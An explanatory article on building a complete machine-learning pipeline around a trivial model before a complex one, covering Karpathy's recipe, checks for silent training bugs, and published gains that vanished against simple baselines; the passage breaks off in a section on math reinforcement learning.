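# Dumb baselines first: building a complete machine-learning pipeline before a complex model

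## What the advice says and where it comes from

"Dumb baselines first" is a rule about the order of work in machine learning. Before trying a complicated model, a researcher builds the whole pipeline, from raw data to final score, around a trivial one, records what trivial methods score, and only then adds complexity, one piece at a time. The aim is to catch bugs that raise no error message and to notice when an apparent improvement is not real. Andrej Karpathy, then director of AI at Tesla, gave the rule its best-known form in an April 2019 blog post, *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, though engineers had been giving much the same advice for years.

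### Training, testing and baselines

Suppose someone wants a program that sorts photographs into ten classes, such as cats, dogs and trucks. They have 60,000 photographs, each labeled with its class. A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. For this task, it takes in the pixels of a photograph and outputs a probability for each of the ten classes. Training means repeatedly adjusting the weights so that the correct class gets a higher probability.

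Training adjusts the network to lower a number called the loss. For this task, the loss is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class, averaged over the photographs. A network that assigns 0.9 to the correct class every time has a loss of about 0.11. One that assigns equal probability to all ten classes has a loss of −ln(0.1), or about 2.30.

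A large enough network can memorise its training photographs, so a low loss on them doesn't show that it will do well on new ones. The researcher therefore holds back, say, 10,000 photographs as a test set, never trains on them, and counts how many the finished network gets right. Many projects also hold back a validation set for choosing between versions of the model. The pipeline is all the code from loading the photographs through training to computing the test score.

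Suppose a network sorts photographs into ten classes and gets 45% of them right. How good that is depends on how well simpler methods would do. Random guessing would get 10% if the classes were equally common, so the network would have learned something. But if 40% of the photographs show cats, a program that always answers "cat" gets 40%, and the network has learned very little. A baseline is a method whose score a new method has to beat. Always answering "cat" is a dumb baseline, which is one so simple that it is hard to implement incorrectly.

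### Karpathy's recipe

Karpathy begins by observing that neural-network training is a "leaky abstraction". In programming, an abstraction is a simple interface that hides the details of how something works. For example, a programmer can fetch a web page with one line of code without thinking about network connections. Software libraries present neural networks the same way, with thirty-line examples that seem to solve the whole problem. The abstraction is leaky because users have to understand the hidden details once their task differs even slightly from the standard one.

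He adds that training "fails silently". Unlike ordinary broken code, which tends to stop with an error, broken training code tends to run to the end and produce a slightly worse network than it should. In one of his examples, a programmer mirrors some of the training images for variety but forgets to mirror their labels. The network can still work pretty well, because it learns to detect the mirrored images and flip its predictions. A silent bug is a mistake like this, which raises no error and only makes results worse or misleading.

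Karpathy concludes that nobody should add a lot of unverified complexity at once. Suppose a researcher adds ten components in an afternoon, and each has a one-in-ten chance of carrying a silent bug. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The score may then be disappointing, or just lower than it could have been, and any of the ten components could be the cause. Adding them one at a time doesn't make bugs any rarer, but when the score fails to move as expected, the component just added is the obvious place to look.

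His process has six stages:

1. **Become one with the data.** Spend hours looking through thousands of examples before touching any network code. Karpathy found duplicates and corrupted labels this way.
2. **Set up the end-to-end skeleton and get dumb baselines.**
3. **Overfit.** Find a model large enough to fit the training set closely, ignoring for now how it does on new data.
4. **Regularize.** Give up some of that fit in return for better results on the validation set, preferably by collecting more data.
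5. **Tune.** Search over the remaining settings, such as the size of each training step.
6. **Squeeze out the juice.** Average several models together, or leave training running for longer.

Building the skeleton thus comes after inspecting the data. Karpathy recommends using a model "that you couldn't possibly have screwed up somehow", such as a linear classifier (a weighted sum of the pixels for each class) or a very tiny network. The researcher then runs a series of small experiments on the complete pipeline and states beforehand what each should show. Almost any result looks plausible afterwards, but if it contradicts a stated prediction, the researcher has to find out why.

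Karpathy lists thirteen habits and checks for this stage. They include fixing the random seed, checking the loss before training starts, measuring human accuracy, overfitting a single batch, and inspecting the data immediately before it enters the network. Another is to train an input-independent baseline, which is the same model with its inputs blanked out, to see how well it scores without them.

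By the third stage, the researcher has a score they trust and a few baseline results to beat. Karpathy's main advice on choosing a serious model is "Don't be a hero," by which he means finding the most closely related paper and copying its simplest architecture that performs well. For photographs he suggests ResNet-50, a standard image network. Researchers can try their own inventions later, but those have to beat the copied network, which replaces the trivial model as the baseline. When there are several sources of input, he adds them one at a time and checks that each brings the improvement he expected.

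The recipe has long been used as teaching material. *Tips & Tricks for Training Neural Networks*, a researcher's web page, tells readers to do everything Karpathy says. Isola (2024) also builds on the recipe in *Hacker's guide to DL*, a lecture in MIT's deep learning course, but warns that the lecture consists of "personal opinions and anecdotes". That disclaimer also applies to Karpathy's recipe, since he offers a process he developed for himself and supports it with his own experiences.

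### Older versions

The idea of a walking skeleton comes from software engineering. Alistair Cockburn, who co-wrote the Agile Manifesto, dates his term to 1996. *Walking Skeleton*, a newsletter post for engineers, gives his definition as "a tiny implementation of the system that performs a small end-to-end function". For a web application, that might be a page that fetches one dummy record from a database and displays it. Cockburn estimates that building one takes between twenty minutes and two weeks. Shank (2009), in *Start with a Walking Skeleton*, argues for building one because a small system that already exercises every communication path gives the team confidence that it is heading in the right direction.

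Martin Zinkevich carried the idea into machine learning at Google. The advice of Zinkevich, in *Rules of Machine Learning*, concerns products, so the pipeline there runs on past evaluation and into the live service. Four of the 43 rules bear on what to do first:

- **Rule 1: don't be afraid to launch without machine learning.** Learning needs data, which a new product lacks. Zinkevich's rule of thumb is that if machine learning would bring a 100% boost, a simple heuristic gets halfway there. An app store can rank apps by number of installs.
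- **Rule 2: design and implement metrics first.** Users' permission is easier to get early, and historical data is useful once a worry turns up. A team also learns which numbers move when the product changes and which never do.
- **Rule 4: start with a simple model and put the effort into the infrastructure.** Going from no model to any model brings the biggest gain, and teams meet far more infrastructure trouble than they expect. With simple features it is easier to confirm that the data reaches the learning algorithm intact and that the learned weights are reasonable. The simple model's scores then become the baseline for testing complex ones.
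- **Rule 5: test the infrastructure separately from the learning.** Engineers should check that columns which ought to contain data do contain it, and that a model gives the same score in the live service as it gave in training.

Zinkevich also reports a silent failure, in which a data table behind Google's Play store went six months without an update but nothing crashed. Refreshing the table raised the install rate by 2%, with no change to any model. However, Zinkevich sets a limit on simplicity in Rule 3, where he says that a complex heuristic is unmaintainable and that a team that has outgrown its simple one should move to machine learning rather than add more hand-written conditions.

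The academic version of the advice appears in *Practical methodology*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016). They tell the reader to choose an error metric and a target, establish a working end-to-end pipeline "as soon as possible", find out which component is limiting the score, and then make incremental changes. They credit much of this to the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng.

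The textbook is less insistent than Karpathy on starting with a dumb model. It suggests logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, if a few well-chosen linear weights might solve the problem, but a suitable deep network for object recognition or translation. It also recommends some mild regularization (anything that discourages memorising) from the start unless there are tens of millions of examples. Karpathy turns off data augmentation, a common form of regularization, while building the skeleton because it is one more opportunity for a bug. The textbook's advice seems meant to produce a first system that performs reasonably, whereas Karpathy wants one he can trust, even if it performs badly for a while.

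### What each half is for

It helps to pull the skeleton and the baselines apart, because a project can have either without the other.

The skeleton pipeline is meant to make the score trustworthy and to show where to work next. In O'Reilly's *Build Your First End-to-End Pipeline*, Emmanuel Ameisen calls the first version "lackluster by design". He argues that once all the pieces are in place, even if they work poorly, a team can see which one is the bottleneck. Without a complete pipeline, people tend to polish whichever part they enjoy.

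Baselines give the score a meaning. Goodfellow and colleagues describe a test for a disease that affects one person in a million. A program that reports "no disease" for everybody is 99.9999% accurate but detects nobody. If a new detector also scores 99.9999%, only a comparison with this trivial program reveals that the detector is no improvement, or that accuracy was the wrong thing to measure. Even a pipeline without bugs can produce an illusory gain, which is a reported improvement that disappears under a fair comparison or a correct measurement.

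Baselines are also more necessary in a machine-learning skeleton than they were in Cockburn's version. A developer can see whether a web page displays its dummy record, but when a training pipeline runs to the end, the researcher knows only that it runs. To learn more, they have to run something whose score they can roughly predict, such as a trivial model.

### The rival rule: start with what might fail

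Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, makes a respectable case for doing something else first. In *Research as a stochastic decision process* (2018), he considers a project whose parts must all succeed, and recommends taking them in order of how much each reveals per unit of time. He used to start with the easiest parts, and would often finish them, hit a fundamental obstacle in the hard one, and have to throw the whole plan away. He also rejects starting with the hardest part, because "hard" can mean either that a part takes a long time or that it is likely to fail. A long calculation of a familiar kind, for example, is slow but unlikely to fail.

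One way to decide which part to do first is to compare how much work an early failure would save. If part A fails with probability *q*<sub>A</sub> and takes time *t*<sub>A</sub>, and likewise for B, then doing A first saves *q*<sub>A</sub> × *t*<sub>B</sub> on average, because B becomes unnecessary if A fails. Doing B first saves *q*<sub>B</sub> × *t*<sub>A</sub>. So A should go first when *q*<sub>A</sub>/*t*<sub>A</sub> is larger than *q*<sub>B</sub>/*t*<sub>B</sub>. In Steinhardt's example, an easy task takes 30 minutes and fails 10% of the time, while a hard one takes 240 minutes and fails 60% of the time. Doing the easy task first saves 24 minutes on average, and doing the hard one first saves 18, so the easy task should go first. If the hard task took only two hours, it should go first instead.

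That calculation assumes that failure shows only at the end of a task. If it can show at any moment, at a constant rate, the quantity to compare is −ln(1 − *q*)/*t*. This is about 0.0035 per minute for the easy task and 0.0038 for the hard one, so the hard task now ranks slightly higher even if it takes four hours. Steinhardt admits that nobody can estimate such numbers well and sorts tasks into rough buckets instead. The evidence here is also personal. Steinhardt made little progress for over a year before adopting the method, then finished a project every four months on average, though other changes also contributed.

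Whether the two rules conflict depends on how much work the skeleton takes and on whether anyone can test the doubtful part without it. They seem to conflict because this one suggests building the skeleton late. Skeletons have many bugs, but people fix them, and a bug in the data loader rarely makes a project fail.

In an invented example, a skeleton on a public dataset takes one day, and there is a 20% chance that its linear baseline is already good enough, which would make the planned method pointless. The method would take twenty days and has a 60% chance of failing. Building the skeleton first saves four days on average (0.2 × 20) and trying the method first saves 0.6 of a day, so by Steinhardt's formula the skeleton should come first. Now suppose that the skeleton needs ten days of data collection and has a 5% chance of ending the project, while two days with pencil and paper have a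 60% chance of exposing a fatal flaw in the central idea. Building the skeleton first then saves a tenth of a day on average and checking the idea first saves six days, so starting with the pipeline would be a mistake.

The pipeline often has to come first, because you can't tell whether a training method works until you can measure its results. Steinhardt points out that if any one of three parts of a set-up is wrong, the method fails, and the experimenter gets no signal until all three are right. Karpathy's argument for the skeleton is nearly the same. Steinhardt also recommends simple baselines, noting that complicated methods often do worse, and suggests checking a few thousand examples before preparing a large dataset, which considerably reduces the time needed to build a ten-day skeleton.

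Karpathy and Steinhardt still disagree about which part to build properly first. Karpathy keeps the model trivial until the rest of the pipeline works. Steinhardt accepts fake components, even one that is given the right answers, but warns against faking the component that is the main source of doubt. Karpathy's order looks better for sorting photographs into ten classes, where the most likely problem is a bug. Steinhardt's looks better for a project that depends on one untested idea, as long as the idea can be tested without much effort.

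### The advice in 2026

By 2026 some AI agents were also following this advice. In March Karpathy released autoresearch, a small project in which an AI coding agent runs experiments without supervision to improve a language model's training code. According to *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained*, a tutorial on the project, the agent may edit only the training script, not the file that handles data and evaluation. Following written instructions, the agent first runs the unmodified script and logs the result as the baseline. It then makes a change, trains for five minutes, and keeps the change if the validation score improves or reverts it if not. A progress chart reproduced by Garry's List shows 83 experiments and 15 kept improvements, with "baseline" as the first entry.

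Fortune (2026) reported that one two-day run of 700 experiments found 20 improvements, which together cut the training time of a larger model by 11%. Other groups have copied the arrangement, including the baseline. The agent's prompt in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) lists "Establish baseline" as a set-up step before the loop of changes. In *Insights from Autoresearch for Solar Panel Segmentation* (2026), where the task is to mark solar panels in images, the agent gets 24 logged experiments, including the baseline. Instructions for a different research agent, on the website Tessl, tell it to look for the "lightest trustworthy comparator" before it considers reproducing anyone's work in full.

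These systems follow only part of the recipe. They have a complete pipeline and a recorded starting score, and they test each change before making the next. But their baselines are not dumb. Autoresearch starts from a working language-model trainer, and the solar panel study starts from a standard deep network. Beating these baselines shows that the agent improved on its starting point, but not whether something much simpler would have done as well. The loop also doesn't require the agent to predict a result before seeing it. The agent keeps any change that scores higher, and some changes score higher by luck. *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained* mentions a new random seed and a gentler start to training that each looked promising in one session but failed to help in a later one.

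## How the checks find bugs that raise no error

A disappointing score is weak evidence of a bug, because correct code also produces networks that make mistakes, and on a new problem nobody knows how many to expect. *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2022) gives this as one reason accuracy can't show whether a training program is correct. The checks in *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* avoid this problem by using small experiments whose correct result the researcher can work out beforehand.

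Three of Karpathy's examples of silent bugs are useful for comparing the checks. In one, already described, the programmer mirrors images but not their labels. In another, a model that should predict the next word receives that word as part of its input, because the code is off by one position. In the third, the programmer means to limit the size of the gradients, a common way to keep training stable, but limits the loss instead. Gradients measure how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly.

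### The loss before training

An untrained network with ten classes should give each class roughly equal probability, so its loss should start near ln 10, or 2.303. If it starts at 8, the weights in the last layer are probably too large, and the network is giving high probability to wrong classes before it has learned anything. Gwardys (2026), in *torchtest2*, found that two families of image networks in the widely used torchvision library start at two to six times the expected loss with ten classes.

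A starting loss well below 2.303 is also suspicious, because an untrained network shouldn't beat guessing. The most likely cause is a mistake in calculating the loss. For example, if half of every batch is blank padding whose loss is counted as zero, the average loss starts at 1.15.

When the classes are unequal, the expected figure changes. Suppose there is one positive example for every ten negatives. A program that always answers "negative" is then right 10 times out of 11, or 90.9% of the time. A network that starts by giving both answers equal probability has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693. Karpathy recommends setting the output bias, a constant added to the network's output, so that the network starts by predicting the true share of positives. That share is 1/11, which requires a bias of ln(1/10), or −2.303, and the starting loss is then

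−(1/11) ln(1/11) − (10/11) ln(10/11) ≈ 0.305.

(Karpathy rounds the share to 0.1, which changes the loss by less than 0.001.) If the loss still starts at 0.693, the bias setting had no effect, and the network will spend its first steps learning that positives are rare. If it starts at 2.19, the programmer probably got the sign of the bias wrong, and the network gives the positive class a probability of 91%.

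This check reveals almost nothing about the data. The loss starts at about 2.303 whether the labels are right, unmirrored or shuffled, because the network hasn't learned anything from them yet. The check catches the capped loss only if the cap is low. With a cap of 1 on each example's loss, the loss starts at exactly 1, but a cap of 5 doesn't change the starting loss.

### Blank inputs

The input-independent baseline, with every input set to zero, should reach 10% accuracy and a loss of 2.303 on ten balanced classes. With one positive to ten negatives, it should reach 90.9% accuracy and a loss of 0.305. The network should do clearly better on the real inputs. If it doesn't, it isn't getting useful information from them, perhaps because the code shuffled the photographs and the labels separately.

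A run on blank images that scores too well also points to a bug. A network that receives the same input every time gives the same answer every time, so its accuracy can't exceed the share of examples in the most common class. If it scores 30% on ten supposedly balanced classes, either the classes aren't balanced or the network is still receiving something other than the pixels. That could be data leakage, in which the network receives information about the right answers that won't be available in real use.

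If a model does better than one trained on blank inputs, that shows only that some information from the input gets through. A network trained on mirrored images will still do far better than one trained on blanks, even if someone forgot to mirror the labels to match. A model that is mistakenly given the word it should predict will also do far better, because blanking the input removes the leaked answer too.

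In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act by trial and reward. In 2017 OpenAI advised researchers in the field to run a similar check by comparing every agent with one that acts at random, because random play, as in the video game *H.E.R.O.*, can easily pass for early learning. OpenAI had also found subtle bugs in six of the ten popular reimplementations of reinforcement-learning algorithms it looked at, and these bugs didn't stop the programs from running.

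### Memorising one batch

Correct code should be able to memorise a handful of examples, even two. Karpathy enlarges the network until the loss reaches its lowest possible value, usually zero, and checks that every prediction matches its label. Failure usually means something is wrong with the loss or the weight updates. The learning rate (the size of each training step) may be zero, or the code may have cut the connection between the loss and the weights.

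How far the loss falls can reveal a bug that the starting loss doesn't. The softmax function turns a network's raw outputs into probabilities. PyTorch, the most widely used neural-network library, includes softmax in its standard classification loss, so a programmer who also puts one at the end of the network applies it twice. The starting loss is still 2.303, because softmax turns ten equal numbers into ten equal probabilities. But the second softmax receives only numbers between 0 and 1. Even if the first gives 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other nine, the second gives the correct class a probability of only *e*/(*e* + 9), or 0.232, so the loss can't fall below −ln(0.232), or 1.46.

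A fall in the loss from 2.30 to 1.46 looks like learning, so only someone who expects the loss to approach zero will notice the bug. Gwardys includes a real case of this bug. A memorising test that required only a 10% fall in the loss missed it.

However, a network can memorise wrong labels as easily as right ones, and it will memorise even faster if it receives the target as an input. A cap of 5 on the loss also goes unnoticed, since the loss starts below the cap and falls. Later in training, when the network gives the correct class a probability below *e*<sup>−5</sup> (about 0.7%), the capped loss stops changing and its gradient is zero, so the network learns nothing from the examples it gets most wrong. A plot of individual examples' losses would reveal the cap, because none would exceed 5.

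### Tracing which input affects which output

Backpropagation can calculate gradients for the inputs as well as the weights, and these show whether a small change in an input would change a particular output. Karpathy uses this to find code that mistakenly mixes information between examples in a batch. He sets the loss to the sum of one example's outputs, calculates the gradients for the inputs, and checks that only that example has nonzero gradients.

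Rearranging a table of numbers with the wrong command can mix up examples. Suppose a batch holds two examples with three numbers each, stored as the rows (a1, a2, a3) and (b1, b2, b3), and the next step needs one example per column. Transposing the table gives the rows (a1, b1), (a2, b2), (a3, b3). PyTorch's `view` command can produce a table of the same shape, but it refills the rows in order, giving (a1, a2), (a3, b1), (b2, b3). Each column then contains numbers from both examples. No error appears because the shape is right, and Karpathy notes that the network will typically still train fairly well because it learns to ignore data from the other examples.

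The method also catches a model that receives its own target as input. If the prediction for the tenth word has a nonzero gradient with respect to the tenth word or any later word, the model has access to the answer.

Batch normalization, a common component, legitimately mixes examples during training because it rescales each one using averages over the batch, so the researcher has to switch the network to its test mode before running the check. Gradients don't exist for whole-number inputs such as word codes, so Gwardys replaces one example with a copy of another and checks that the outputs for the remaining examples stay the same. This check exposed a bug in GCViT, an image network in the popular timm library. The code assigned information about one image to parts of another, so a prediction depended on which other images were in the batch. The raw outputs changed by up to 0.01, compared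 with an average size of 0.21. Gwardys notes that loss and accuracy curves can't reveal the bug.

Labels play no part in this check, so it can't detect unmirrored ones.

### Looking at the data just before the network

The remaining check is to convert the exact numbers entering the network back into pictures and look at them alongside their labels. Karpathy calls this the only "source of truth", since pictures viewed any earlier don't show what the code does to them afterwards. It is the only one of the five checks that finds the unmirrored labels. If a network sorts road signs and the code mirrors half the images without changing their labels, about ten of every twenty signs for left or right turns will point the opposite way from their labels.

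Looking at examples works well for finding frequent mistakes but badly for rare ones. If one label in 10,000 is corrupt, somebody who views 200 random examples has a 2% chance of seeing one. The viewing code can also hide a bug. In another of Karpathy's examples, a network starts from previously trained weights, but the pipeline subtracts a different pixel average from the one used in the original training. If the viewing code adds that wrong average back, the picture looks correct.

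For large language models, the data that reaches the network in training is a list of tokens (words or pieces of words), with a mask that marks which of them count towards the loss. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check the training of such models. The system compares every row of a set of test data with the output of the model developer's official template and tokenizer. The researchers found twelve problems with tokens or masks, eleven of which raised no error. In one, the mask for GLM-5.3-Flash skipped the end-of-reply token, so training never taught the model when to stop.

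### A controlled test

Gwardys's torchtest2 runs 18 checks on one batch, typically in about a second. They include versions of four of Karpathy's checks: the starting loss, memorising, input gradients and mixed-up examples. To measure what the checks catch, Gwardys injected 17 kinds of silent bug into 103 working models and used the results to improve the tool. He then stopped changing it and tried it on 191 models from families it had not been tested on, using 15 of the 17 bugs. A tool got credit only if it failed the broken model and passed its healthy version.

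On the unfamiliar models, torchtest2 detected 78% of the bugs. A 2019 set of checks detected 40%, and a monitor that watched 100 training steps for symptoms such as exploding gradients detected 48%. Memorising one batch detected 22%, and merely running one training step detected almost nothing. The rates differ greatly between bugs:

| Injected bug | torchtest2 | 2019 checks | Training monitor | Memorising one batch |
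|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate is zero | 94% | 76% | 87% | 96% |
| Last layer never updated | 94% | 76% | 87% | 2% |
| Half of an input ignored | 98% | 3% | 9% | 0% |
| Examples mixed within the batch | 61% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Random dropout left on after training | 0% | 1% | 2% | 0% |
| All 15 kinds | 78% | 40% | 48% | 22% |

The dropout figure is zero because torchtest2 reports that finding as a warning rather than a failure. Including warnings, it detected 70% of those cases.

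The 22% is somewhat unfair to Karpathy, since this memorising test again required only a 10% fall in the loss. A stricter test would catch more bugs like the double softmax, but it still wouldn't catch most of the bugs in the table, because a network can memorise a few examples while ignoring half of each input.

Of the 191 healthy models, 11 failed at least one torchtest2 check, compared with 45 for the 2019 checks and 24 for the monitor. Repeating the test with other random seeds brought the total to 14, and Gwardys examined each one. Five were false alarms and one came from shrinking the model for the test. The other eight findings were correct, though not all were bugs. In three of the models, for example, padding changed the predictions despite an instruction to disregard it.

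Gwardys was testing his own tool, using bugs he chose and monitor thresholds he set. Choosing the 191 models before running anything guards against tuning the tool to fit them, but torchtest2 has at least one check designed for each kind of bug he injected. So the 78% is good evidence that the checks work on unfamiliar models, but it is a poor estimate of the share of real bugs they would catch.

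### Bugs outside the model

Gwardys also tested the tool on real bugs, with much less encouraging results. Other researchers had reproduced 28 PyTorch bugs from the programming forum Stack Overflow. Thirteen stopped with an error, six were really questions, and nine were silent. A tool that tests a model before training could in principle catch only three of those nine, and three of 18 silent training errors from a separate collection. Gwardys managed to recreate five of these six bugs, and the tool flagged all five. Most of the 21 silent bugs that such a tool could not catch were in the code around the model, such as data loading, the training loop, the accuracy calculation, or communication between processors.

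This favours running the whole pipeline over testing the model alone, but it doesn't show that an end-to-end skeleton would have caught the other 21. It probably would have caught some of them. In one, the code shuffled inputs and labels independently, and a comparison with blank inputs should expose that immediately.

Another bug was an accuracy calculation that compared tables of mismatched shape. In the simplest version, the code compares each prediction with every label instead of only with its own label. A program that always answers "cat" would still score the expected 10% on ten balanced classes, so the dumb baseline would not reveal the bug. Memorising one batch would reveal it if the researcher also looked at the accuracy, because perfect predictions on two photographs from different classes would score 50% instead of 100%.

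At least seven of the 18 training errors involved several processors working together, so a skeleton that runs on one processor would never execute the faulty code.

### Comparing with a run known to be correct

Large training runs need checks that continue after training starts, and watching the loss isn't enough. In *Deep4ge*, Jahan (2026) collected 14,227 training runs, 9,845 of them with an injected fault. Jahan kept only faults that measurably changed the final accuracy, but in three of the seven fault categories the loss curves still closely followed those of healthy runs. A standard classifier trained to recognise faulty runs from their final measurements scored 0.816 on F1, which combines missed faults and false alarms. The dumb baseline of always answering "faulty" scored 0.818. With measurements from the whole run, the classifier scored 0.825, barely better than the baseline, though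 fairer measures showed that it had learned something.

A silent bug affected the training of BLOOM-176B, a language model that occupied 384 graphics processors for three and a half months in 2022. The engineers split most layers across processors but kept a full copy of some small layers on each. The bug limited the gradients of those small layers on only the first processor, so the copies slowly drifted apart. The loss looked normal, and the problem went unnoticed for ten days.

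*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents TrainCheck, a tool to catch such errors. It records the behavior of training programs known to work, derives rules that always held, and reports when a new run breaks one. For BLOOM, the relevant rule is that copies of the same weights must stay equal. In a small reproduction, TrainCheck reported the bug one step after it first took effect. It caught 18 of 20 real silent errors within one step, while detectors based on loss and accuracy caught two. Its false-alarm rate stayed below 2% when it derived its rules from five or six similar programs. These results again come from the tool's own developers.

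A simpler version of the same program can also serve as the reference. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *TTrace*, compare training on many processors with training on one, where mistakes are less likely. In their example, a silent bug took 4,000 steps, or more than six hours, to produce a 3% difference in the loss, whereas comparing the numbers inside the network takes a single step. They detected 11 known bugs and 3 new ones this way. On a smaller scale, Karpathy recommends writing a slow, explicit version of a calculation first and checking that the fast version gives the same result.

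A training run can look healthy and still contain many bugs. In September and October 2026, Wen and colleagues at Amazon found 61 problems while preparing five language models for training, and 32 of them were silent. They first found 29 of those 32 by comparing individual parts of the training with a trusted reference, and only one by checking that whole runs trained stably.

In one case, the loading code had swapped the rows and columns of some of gpt-oss-20b's weight tables. The tables were square, so their shape didn't change. Training began at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, but the loss then fell and the run passed the stability checks, which don't test the loss's actual value. A loss of 17.08 is about what a model would get by guessing evenly among 26 million tokens, more than any language model has in its vocabulary. Karpathy's check of the starting loss would have caught this bug,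 although for an already trained model the expected value has to come from a correct copy of the model rather than from a formula.

A new method has no correct copy to compare with, so a trusted skeleton might help. Jiang and colleagues tested TrainCheck with rules drawn from different sets of programs. Of the errors TrainCheck could catch, rules from two healthy configurations of the same pipeline detected 91%, rules from two similar pipelines detected 82%, and rules from five randomly chosen tutorials detected 76%. So earlier healthy runs of a project's own pipeline make a good reference. But many of the misses involved specialised features that the example programs rarely used, and a skeleton built around a linear classifier would supply no rules for layers it doesn't contain.

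## Published gains that disappeared against simple baselines

Suppose a new network sorts 45% of photographs correctly and an older method sorts 42%. Even if the code has no bugs, the three extra points may be an illusory gain, for any of these reasons:

- Nobody tried something simpler. A linear classifier might get 46%.
- The researchers spent a month tuning the new network and ran the old method on its default settings. With the same care, the old method might also get 45%.
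- Some test photographs also appear in the training set, and the new network, being larger, has memorised more of them. This is a form of data leakage.
- The difference is noise. Training the same network again with another random seed might move its score by three points.
- The metric rewards something trivial, such as guessing the commonest class whenever the network is unsure.

### Predicting the effects of switching genes on and off

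Biologists can switch a gene off or turn it up and measure how the activity of a cell's other genes changes. Doing this for every gene is expensive, so several groups have trained neural networks to predict the results. Some of these are foundation models, large networks trained first on broad data (here, measurements from millions of cells) and then adapted to a task. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared five foundation models and two other deep networks with very simple methods.

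Their first test used an experiment in which biologists had increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. The networks trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other 62 pairs. One baseline always predicted no change. The other, the additive baseline, summed the two single-gene effects on a logarithmic scale. If increasing gene A's activity doubles the activity of a third gene, and increasing gene B's triples it, the additive baseline predicts a sixfold rise for the pair. Neither baseline used any data on pairs. All seven networks had substantially larger errors than the additive baseline.

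Of 124,000 measurements, 5,035 differed from the additive prediction by more than chance would explain. The networks were no better than the no-change baseline at finding these exceptions, where a complex model might still be useful. For most genes, three of the networks made the same prediction regardless of which pair of genes the biologists had made more active.

The second test was to predict the effect of perturbing a gene that was missing from the training data. The dumb baseline was the average result over all the perturbations in the training set. None of the networks consistently beat it or a small linear model. In a Pfizer study, *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) also found that a simple baseline outperformed the best deep models.

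The papers that introduced these networks included baselines, but some were easy to beat. According to Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, the linear model in the paper on scGPT, one of the foundation models, seems to have predicted no change for any unseen gene. Another comparison method was not designed for unseen genes.

### Two readings of a tie

If a complex method only ties with a dumb baseline, either the method adds nothing or the test doesn't separate good methods from bad ones. The second explanation is plausible for gene data, because many perturbations have small effects and the measurements are noisy.

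Suppose a gene's true change is *δ*, and a method estimates it correctly on average but with a random error of standard deviation *s*. The method's expected squared error is *s*², while predicting no change gives *δ*². So predicting no change has a lower expected error whenever |*δ*| is smaller than *s*, even though the method has learned something real. *Bias-variance analysis*, a supplement to a 2025 benchmark in *Genome Biology*, similarly shows that a model with no perturbation effect can get a lower squared error than the true model.

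When a method only ties a dumb baseline, a positive control can show whether the method or the test is at fault. The control is a prediction known to be good. For example, a biologist could repeat the experiment and score the second set of results as if they were a model's predictions. If even these barely beat the baseline, the test is too weak to judge the method, but if they beat it easily, the problem is the method.

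*Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* (Miller et al., 2025) tested how well 13 metrics separated positive and negative controls on 14 datasets. Common metrics, including mean squared error, often separated them poorly. Metrics that ranked predictions, or gave some genes more weight than others, separated them more consistently. On these better metrics, the deep models beat the average, the no-change baseline and the linear model, and sometimes the additive baseline.

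This reply is serious because it chooses metrics by how they score the controls, which is much better than choosing them by which model wins. It may also explain why the networks' predictions varied so little. Minimising unweighted squared error on noisy data pushes a network's predictions towards the average, and *Diversity by Design* (2025) reports that training on a weighted error gives better models. The authors have an interest in the result, though, since Miller heads machine learning at Shift Bioscience, which, as Drug Discovery News reported, promotes such models for finding drug targets.

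But the reply doesn't overturn all of the earlier study. A metric that favours average predictions can't explain why the additive baseline won, because that baseline makes a different prediction for every pair. The test on unseen genes could also detect differences between methods, because a linear model that used perturbation results from a different type of cell consistently beat all the others. The replacement metrics also have weaknesses. Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025), in *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, point out that scoring only the genes that changed most leaves out all the negative examples, so a model isn't penalised for predicting changes in genes that stayed the same.

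The most useful evidence comes from a larger experiment that kept an ordinary error measure. Cole, Huizing and colleagues (2026) tested more than 600 models in *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction*. They also found no clear benefit from foundation models on the dataset that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had used for pairs, but they found clear differences on a larger dataset with about 2,000 perturbations in each of four cell types. They estimated the experimental error as well, which limits how accurate predictions can be and serves as a positive control. In one cell type, a simple method closed 77% of the gap between the training average and that limit.

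So the small dataset was a poor test, at least for unseen genes. The best results came from a more complex model that combined descriptions of genes from several foundation models. But the method that closed 77% of the gap averaged the effects of the genes most similar to the unseen one, using a single set of descriptions derived from a network of known protein interactions. Three elaborate generative methods using the same descriptions did no better. Cole and colleagues work at GenBio AI, a company that builds biological foundation models, which makes this last finding more credible.

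The metrics have had bugs, including an instructive recent one, and ignoring them would make my reading of the dispute too generous to either side.

 

Many methods predict a single average profile for each perturbation, but the evaluation software requires one row per cell, so it copies that profile many times. Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues (2026), in *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models*, show that the standard significance test then treats the copies as independent measurements. With 100 copies and 100 untreated cells, the test statistic is 7.6 times too large, so a negligible 0.3 becomes 2.3, above the usual threshold of 1.96. In their data, 67% of 621 million predicted effects counted as significant. When they raised the number of genes covered by precision, one metric that relied on this test, from 50 to as many as 4,000, the best method changed in 86.7% of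 comparisons. For the other three metrics, it changed in at most 33.3%.

### Language models with understated starting scores

In reinforcement learning for mathematics, a language model attempts problems and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. In 2025, several popular papers reported large gains from poor rewards. One of them, *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. Rewarding answers at random raised the score by 21.4 points, compared with 28.8 for rewarding correct answers.

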